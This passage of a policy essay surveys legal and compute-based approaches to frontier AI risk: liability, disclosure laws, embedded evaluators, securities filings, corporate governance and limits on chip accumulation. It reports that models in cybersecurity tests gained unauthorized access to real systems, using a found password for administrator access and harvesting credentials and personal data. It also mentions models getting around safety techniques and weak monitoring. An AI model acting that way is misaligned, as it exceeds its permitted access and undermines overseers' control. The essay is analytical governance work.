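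In court, though, the injured person has to name a precaution that a careful developer would have taken. That is hard because, as Pachocki admits, no developer has solved alignment or monitoring, so the company can reply that it did everything its field knew how to do. Negligence law also deals mostly with how carefully a company did something, and seldom with whether it should have done it at all.

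Strict liability is a tougher rule that applies to activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Whoever carries on the activity pays for the harm it does, however careful they were. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* for treating frontier AI development in much the same way.

To decide whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous", many US courts weigh six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute:

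- how high the risk of some harm is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its danger outweighs its value to the community

The companies' own statements would help a plaintiff most on the size of the harm and on whether care can remove the risk. The best example is the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the company's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic adds that its models have got better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Unlike Hubinger's estimate, the prospectus is the company's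 own statement, so a plaintiff could hold the company to it.

Such warnings would show that Anthropic foresaw the danger, but the plaintiff must still prove, even under strict liability, that a particular model caused a particular injury. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the developer would argue that the terrorist's crime was the real cause. It could also argue that the warnings are about future systems.

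The remaining factors are less favorable to plaintiffs. A developer would say that AI is in common use, and the plaintiff would reply that only a handful of companies train frontier models. Location hardly matters for a product that people use everywhere. The judge would also have to weigh the danger against the technology's value, which the companies say is very high. The Institute's newer *Restatement (Third)* drops location and value, leaving only whether the activity is uncommon and whether it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone is careful. The case for strict liability is considerably better in a state that follows the newer version.

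#### Charging for near-misses

Even strict liability would not make developers pay for the worst outcomes. Weil points out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. A bankrupt company cannot pay damages, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. A developer that thinks only about its legal bills can therefore ignore these catastrophes when it decides how much to spend on safety.

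Weil proposes that courts charge for this risk earlier, when an AI system does some smaller harm that its developer can pay for. The court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer had risked. In the simplest version of the calculation, the developer's conduct carried a probability p of a catastrophe costing L and a probability q of the smaller accident, and the punitive damages after the accident would be pL/q. The developer faces those damages with probability q, so their expected cost is pL, the same as the expected cost of the catastrophe.

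For example, a model might have a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that does $10 million of damage, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. If the accident happened, the court would order the developer to pay $10 million in compensation and $10 billion in punitive damages.

That award would be 1,000 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. A statute that set the formula in advance would give companies fair warning, which was one of the Court's concerns, but courts might still strike down so large a multiple.

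The proposal also fails for extinction. With the $80 quadrillion loss above, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and the same 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident, the award after the smaller accident would be $8 trillion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so the award would bankrupt the company, which would again not pay for most of the risk it created.

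Developers might also respond by preventing small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil warns of these "strong incentives to eliminate warning shots". He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. A developer would then owe a great deal if its model escaped its controls and did minor damage, but little extra if a chatbot gave bad tax advice. This is sensible, but it requires a court to judge which precautions would work against a disaster that has never happened. And if a catastrophe came without any smaller accident first, there would be no earlier case in which a court could have awarded these damages.

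By 2026 Weil had added compulsory insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a framework in which the required cover rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurers would want to see good safeguards before agreeing to cover a developer, so liability would influence developers before any harm occurred. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Requiring full cover would therefore amount to banning the riskiest models, but the public would be left with the worst of the risk if the law accepted partial cover.

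Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the core policy problem by making developers bear the risks they create. He has the better argument for ordinary accidents, because a developer that expects to pay damages will look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. For catastrophes, his proposal depends on a court estimating their probability, and experts' estimates differ enormously.

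### Disclosure and safety laws

California, New York and the European Union have laws aimed at the most capable models. All three use the size of a training run as their main trigger.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In effect | Since January 1, 2026 | Due on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
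| Revenue threshold | $500 million a year for the main duties | $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

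A training run that used 10,000 chips continuously for 100 days would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American thresholds and nine times the European one.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or evaded its developer's control. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow SB 53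 closely.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This is relevant to the suspicion that the companies' warnings are sales talk, because a company would break the law by knowingly inventing a danger, just as it would by knowingly hiding one. However, a prosecutor would have trouble proving what the company believed.

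The American laws are weak because each company writes its own standard. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to guarantee its safeguards in advance. The law requires a company that makes such a change to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but doesn't let the state reject the change. The fines are also small. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

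Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as transparency measures suited to a time when the risks were less clear. Anthropic supported all three, and Amodei now wants binding tests modeled on aviation safety.

The EU's law goes further. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. The fines are large enough to matter. If Anthropic earned $16.8 billion every quarter for a year, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion.

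These duties apply to models that a company offers in the EU. A company could avoid most of them by keeping its best model for its own research, as OpenAI might do with its planned automated AI researcher. California's internal-use summaries cover that case, but they only keep the state informed.

### Inspectors inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

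That week, more than 100 researchers and organization leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how to make such access credible. They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and companies to admit several organizations with different expertise. They also said no frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or tie its payment to its findings.

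On October 15, Anthropic announced an arrangement that gave employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

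Neither company quite meets the letter's conditions. Anthropic gives its deepest access to a single organization, and its other evaluators also have less freedom to publish. OpenAI has brought in more organizations, but its right to ask for delays could matter a great deal if a finding were urgent.

A review that METR published on October 20 shows some of what outsiders can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version,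 METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is useful because readers of the public report alone could not have known about the withheld examples. It is also a warning about the future, because the models' limited capability is a safeguard that Anthropic is working to remove. But METR can only publish its opinion, and cannot make Anthropic improve its monitoring or delay a model.

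Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers at the companies under evaluation. Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also does not address the fear of losing future access, which might lead an evaluator to soften its report. Any inspector whom a company can decline to invite back faces the same problem. METR's review was harsh enough to suggest that this fear had not silenced it, but this is only one published case.

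Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also stresses that access doesn't guarantee good results. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, notes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Poor inspection could be worse than none if it falsely reassures people. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

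The US government has encouraged outside audits without requiring them. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI business signed a White House accord with four points, including internal controls and independent audits. The accord is voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

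On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31. They are also to set control standards and arrange independent reviews in January. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds, in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), that the parties had not yet fully defined the "key areas" the new controls should monitor.

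The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them, or could agree to a scope that left out the main risks. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from the stricter rules she wants, but the accord does leave this gap. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

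Lawmakers could solve part of this by making audits mandatory and choosing the auditors themselves. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports interest in mandatory audits in California and dozens of countries. But public inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

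### Consumer law and the state lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new AI law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Anthropic discloses the FTC's demand in its prospectus.

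In a deception case, the FTC would compare what a company told its customers with what it knew. A company might face such a case if it called a product safe while writing elsewhere that it could not reliably monitor such products. The FTC can also call a practice unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if the benefits do not outweigh that injury. Because likely injury is enough, the agency doesn't have to wait for the harm to occur. But an FTC case usually ends in an order to change a practice, with fines only if the company later breaks the order. The agency has mostly pursued misleading advertisements and careless handling of data, and a case about loss of control would be very different.

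Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built protections for different ages and wants to work with the states.

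These suits concern injuries to individual users, so a victory would have little direct bearing on superintelligence. They could still matter indirectly, because they would test how far a court will hold a developer responsible for its model's outputs and actions, and the attorneys general could obtain internal safety documents that no disclosure law covers.

### What a prospectus must say

US securities law requires a company that offers shares to the public to describe the material factors that make the shares a risky investment. If the prospectus contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact, buyers who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews such filings but does not vouch for them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states in its first pages, as every prospectus must,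 that no regulator has judged its accuracy or adequacy.

The prospect of such suits seems to have made Anthropic unusually candid. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk factors in the company's filing run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also concedes that its models' capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and validate safety measures.

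A company can write at length about risk without being frank about the worst one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger because it wants to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about risks to people other than investors, and calls for a second kind of prospectus addressed to the public.

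Chakravorti has identified a limit of securities law rather than a fault in the filing. The law protects people who buy shares, and they can lose no more than they paid. It also rewards companies for disclosing risks rather than for reducing them. An investor whom Anthropic has warned about a catastrophic risk will find it hard to sue if the risk materializes, so a thorough list of dangers protects the company while it goes ahead. The public gets no right to object, though the detailed admissions in the filing may be useful in other lawsuits.

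### Who controls the company

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to build a duty to the public into their corporate structures. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, and capped investors' returns. In late 2024 it proposed handing control to the for-profit side.

*Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. The letter mainly argued that the plan would make OpenAI's public purpose harder to enforce. A charity's directors have a legal duty to its purpose, and the attorneys general can sue them for breaching it. The proposed for-profit would have been a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Only its shareholders could sue over that balance, and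 most of them would want more profit. The signatories also feared that the plan would undermine the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it instead.

OpenAI then changed the plan. The restructuring, completed in October 2025, removed the cap on returns but let the nonprofit keep the power to appoint and remove the for-profit's directors. The attorneys general got OpenAI to agree that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release. The critics got much of what they asked for, but almost the same people sat on both boards, which makes it less likely that one board would overrule the other.

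Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the objection about who can sue applies to it. Its extra safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, and the board could replace the chief executive or stop a project. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

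Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks well suited to governing a company, but its members don't seem to have been chosen for their knowledge of AI safety. The arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who would sacrifice safety for profit, but it does much less to protect the public from the founders' mistakes, because nobody outside the company can require the trustees to act.

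### Before the harm or after it

People can claim compensation only after an injury, and investors can sue only after a financial loss. Near-miss damages require at least a small accident, although the prospect of paying them might make a developer more careful beforehand. The danger that the companies describe may leave no court to hear a claim, so any measure against it has to work before the harm occurs.

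The evaluators, the FTC and the regulators who enforce the disclosure laws can all act in time, but most have little power to stop anything. California and New York can punish a company for failing to publish or follow its plan, but not for having a bad one. METR can report that a safeguard is weak. The European Commission can take a model off the market, though by then the company may have been using it internally for months.

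Only the companies' own boards have clear authority to stop a training run in progress. The members of OpenAI's nonprofit board have a duty that two attorneys general can enforce in court. Anthropic's directors have to consider the public, but the public cannot sue them if they don't.

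## Why some want computing power to accumulate more slowly

Some critics want to slow compute accumulation, the growth in the number of AI chips and data centers that companies and countries hold. No company can start a training run without chips, electricity and a data center, and outsiders can do little to stop a run once it has started. A limit on this growth would take effect well before anyone trained a dangerous model, and enforcing it would not require looking inside any model.

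### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, measures computing power in H100-equivalents in its database *AI Chip Owners*. Nvidia began selling the H100 chip in 2022, and Epoch rates other chips by how many operations per second they can perform compared with it. One of Google's recent chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running, because installation can take months. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

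Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the two for 2025 come from Epoch AI's work on frontier companies.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute used to train a frontier language model, since 2020 | 5× | 5 months |
| OpenAI's total compute, through 2025 | about 4× | 6 months |
| World stock of AI chips, in 2025 | about 3× | 8 months |
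| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Computing power per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5× | 20 months |

The stock of computing power cannot keep tripling each year if annual sales grow only 2.5-fold. Companies bought roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If they bought 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock would still grow very fast, reaching about 53 million by the end of the year, 2.7 times its size a year earlier.

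A few companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

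OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent most of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together, the five probably used less than half of the chips then running. OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years.

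AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investors' tally, attributes $730 billion in signed compute contracts to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic. These figures include some maximum amounts that the companies may never spend. For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

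Anthropic cannot cancel about $442 billion of its contracts except in narrow cases, such as a serious breach by the supplier. It therefore has a financial reason to oppose a later limit on computing power, because it might have to pay for compute that the limit prevented it from using.

All these chips need electricity. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that they used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and gives a slightly lower projection for 2030, equal to about 3% of world demand. These figures include data centers that do no AI work. The agency also described 93 large "AI factories" with a projected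 capacity of around 50 gigawatts, according to Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

### The reasons for slowing it

A developer with more chips can train larger models, do more experiments to find better methods, and run more copies of a finished model. Limiting the stock of chips would restrain all three, while limiting the size of training runs would directly restrain only the first. Epoch estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

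The number of copies matters most if AI systems can do AI research themselves. If each copy needed its own server of eight H100s, 16 million H100s could run 2 million copies. The real number could be much higher, because one server can usually handle many conversations at once. The journalist Lovely notes in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that some safety advocates think enough copies of a human-level system could be dangerous even if the system never improved itself.

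Regulators can also count chips, unlike ideas. A better training method may fit in an email, but a large data center needs land, cooling and as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, even though Epoch AI has no right to inspect them.

Finding out who uses the chips, and for what, is harder. Epoch's range for Google DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among its AI lab, cloud customers and other products. A government could require Google to disclose this. But the same chip can be used to train a frontier model or select advertisements, so a limit on the total stock of chips would also restrict much harmless work.

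A limit would be easier to enforce because only a few companies make the essential parts. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of AI compute. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-speed memory these chips need. Epoch AI identified memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor, as the main bottlenecks in chip production in 2025.

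A handful of governments could control most of the supply of AI chips. OpenAI has begun designing its own chips, but it still needs someone to manufacture them. China's separate supply chain is a larger gap in that control, though so far a small one. Epoch estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

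Scarce chips would also give people more time to react to a dangerous advance. Suppose a developer discovered a way to train dangerous models and the method leaked. Anyone who already had enough chips running could start using it within days. If they first had to build a gigawatt data center, that would take about two years, which governments could use to respond.

Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. If each performed a thousand trillion operations a second, and the site achieved 30% of that in practice, it could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the California and New York laws begin to apply, in under three days. Every additional site like this gives someone else the means to copy an advance quickly, and gives a system that has escaped its developer another place to run.

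Some also worry that if AI comes to do much of the world's intellectual work, the owners of the chips could have the power to decide who can use it and on what terms. Even leading developers already depend on their rivals. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's older Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

This last reason is a weaker argument for slower growth than the others. A limit might stop the largest owners from gaining more power over everyone else, but it would let them keep the chips they have and could protect them from new competitors.

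### OpenAI's chips and the compute overhang

OpenAI once argued for moving quickly because compute was scarce. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it wrote that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe". Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which some people expect to take years and others days. OpenAI thought that building AGI soon would probably make takeoff slower, "due to less of a compute overhang", as Lovely quotes it.

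A compute overhang is existing computing power that nobody yet uses for frontier AI, so progress could jump once somebody does. Suppose the first AGI needs 10 million H100 chips. If the world has 20 million, its developer can at most double the system's compute before someone has to make more chips. If the world has 200 million, the developer might increase it 20-fold as fast as it can rent the chips. OpenAI argued that it is safer to reach AGI while chips are still scarce.

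In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Lovely replied the next day with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI wants a slow takeoff, because that leaves more time to make AI safe.
2. One of its reasons for building AGI soon is that chips are scarce now, which would slow the takeoff.
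3. Altman's plan would make chips more plentiful.
4. The plan would therefore undo the advantage that OpenAI had given as a reason to hurry.

Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise the $7 trillion, but wrote that even 1% of that sum would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment. OpenAI had also argued that short timelines make it easier for developers to coordinate. Lovely found this far from obvious but set it aside, so the criticism applies only to OpenAI's argument about overhang.

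Some people defended Altman by distinguishing a growing supply of chips from an overhang. They argued that an overhang builds up when chips become cheap and plentiful but nobody is using them for advanced AI, until a discovery lets developers use them all at once. If developers use each new chip as it arrives, the defenders argued, they see problems as they go, and progress is fast but steady. The defenders added that AI chips suit today's kind of model, so a system with a very different design might not run well on them.

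Critics answered that chip factories make whatever sells, so building more of them would make flexible chips cheaper too. They also pointed out that speeding up AI cannot always slow the takeoff. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, superintelligence might arrive the next day. A slow takeoff requires something to hold AI back. If the supply of chips is what holds it back, a developer who wants a slow takeoff has the most reason not to increase that supply.

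I would not expect either side to settle this without knowing whether AGI is waiting for chips or for ideas.

If a shortage of chips is delaying AGI, the defenders are right that few would sit idle, because AGI would arrive as soon as there were enough. But Altman's plan would make it arrive earlier, and the new factories would keep supplying chips during the takeoff. If a missing idea is delaying AGI, the extra chips would accumulate until someone had that idea. In both cases, the plan would make chips less scarce just when OpenAI's argument depends on their being scarce, so Lovely's criticism holds.

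The figures for 2025 also weaken the defense. The five leading developers probably used less than half of the AI chips running that year. The rest were used for other work, but their owners could reassign or rent out many of them if a discovery made that profitable.

OpenAI has kept pursuing chips, and in June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running models that it developed with Broadcom, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, reports in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that Jalapeño delivers more peak output per kilowatt than the commercial systems in a public benchmark. That would let OpenAI run more copies of a model on the same electricity. The $7 trillion figure also looks less absurd now, since Morales puts the spending behind the IEA's projection for 2030 at $4 trillion across the industry.

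### Whether growth will slow without a policy

Epoch AI argued, using figures from mid-2025, that growth in computing power would soon slow anyway, which might make a limit unnecessary. Investors are unsure what AI will earn, so they prefer to expand in stages and see what each stage earns before funding the next. Each stage also has a longer lead time, the wait between planning a new model and deploying it, because larger investments require kinds of construction that take longer.

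| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Estimated lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

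Epoch concluded that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Epoch said the effect could be half as large. It also noted that xAI had built Colossus 1 in 122 days, although such projects typically take one to two years.

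Two other limits may also slow the growth of computing power. Developers have been training their models for about 1.4 times as long each year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI expects training times to stop increasing around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips, which cannot continue forever. Epoch AI calculates that once their share can no longer grow, continuing to quadruple their compute each year would require the industry's spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

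The leading companies showed little sign of a slowdown in 2026. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That was a faster increase than the lead-time analysis had assumed. Across the industry, Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant.

Companies can also pay to wait less. Anthropic spent $3.4 billion to take over another firm's orders for gas turbine generators, skipping a six-year waitlist and getting 1.7 gigawatts of capacity sooner, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. Taking over existing orders does not by itself produce more turbines, so the deal is better evidence that one company can shorten its wait than that the whole industry can.

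If Epoch is right, a policy to slow growth is less necessary, but there is still a case for one. Altman and Pachocki think AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, so a delay from 2030 to 2035 could come too late to matter. The slowdown also depends on investors' doubts. If AI began to earn enormous profits, investors would have less reason to wait, and if it sped up construction, builders would need less time. In that situation, which critics fear most, growth would be least likely to slow by itself.

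A legal limit set near the growth rate Epoch forecasts would impose little burden if the forecast proved correct, and would slow growth if computing power would otherwise grow faster. Long lead times would also make such a limit easier to introduce, since a government can know about a planned chip factory years before it produces anything.

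## The limits on computing power that have been proposed

The laws in California, New York and the European Union use the size of a training run to determine which developers must publish plans or test their models, but none of them caps that size. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and a few politicians have proposed such caps, as well as restrictions on chips, data centers or research.

At 30% of its peak speed, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 37 minutes and one of 10^27 FLOP in 26 days.

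### A target for growth

The mildest proposal is to let training runs keep growing, but more slowly. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 online essay, proposes that the world's largest training run grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The essay models this target on the Paris climate agreement's 2°C goal. The number came from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI.

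Growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year multiplies the limit by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, every year and by 100 over ten years. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. A training run that grew at that pace for ten years would become about a million times larger.

The essay's limit starts at 10^24 FLOP on January 1, 2022. If it started when an agreement was reached, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to delay the talks. But the early start makes the target far stricter than its growth rate suggests. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after a training run of about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the target, OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029 to release it.

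The ceiling for 2026 is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which Colossus 2 could reach in about four hours. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast of AI computing power, estimates that OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, would have enough chips in 2026 for a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The ceiling would not rise to that level until 2040.

One reader objected that every developer without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. The author replied that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though some countries already had the weapons, and that the essay proposed a target rather than a treaty. The essay deliberately names no enforcer and no single justification, so that people can support the target for different reasons. Training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year, so developers do not seem to have heeded the proposal.

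Another reader worried that a limit that grew more slowly than hardware improved would create a compute overhang. The target doubles every 18 months, slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip has historically doubled about every two years. The limit would therefore keep up with improvements in a single chip, but not with growth in the world's stock of chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued while the largest permitted run grew 1.6-fold a year, the gap between them would widen about 100-fold in a decade, and a developer that broke the limit could make an enormous jump. Any proposal that restricts training but lets chips accumulate has the same problem.

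### Two fixed caps and a license

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes two fixed caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The computation that goes into a model could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and the model could not run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. About 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed would reach the second cap.

A system at the speed cap, running at peak speed, could train a model up to the first cap of 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. At 30% of peak speed, training would take just over a year.

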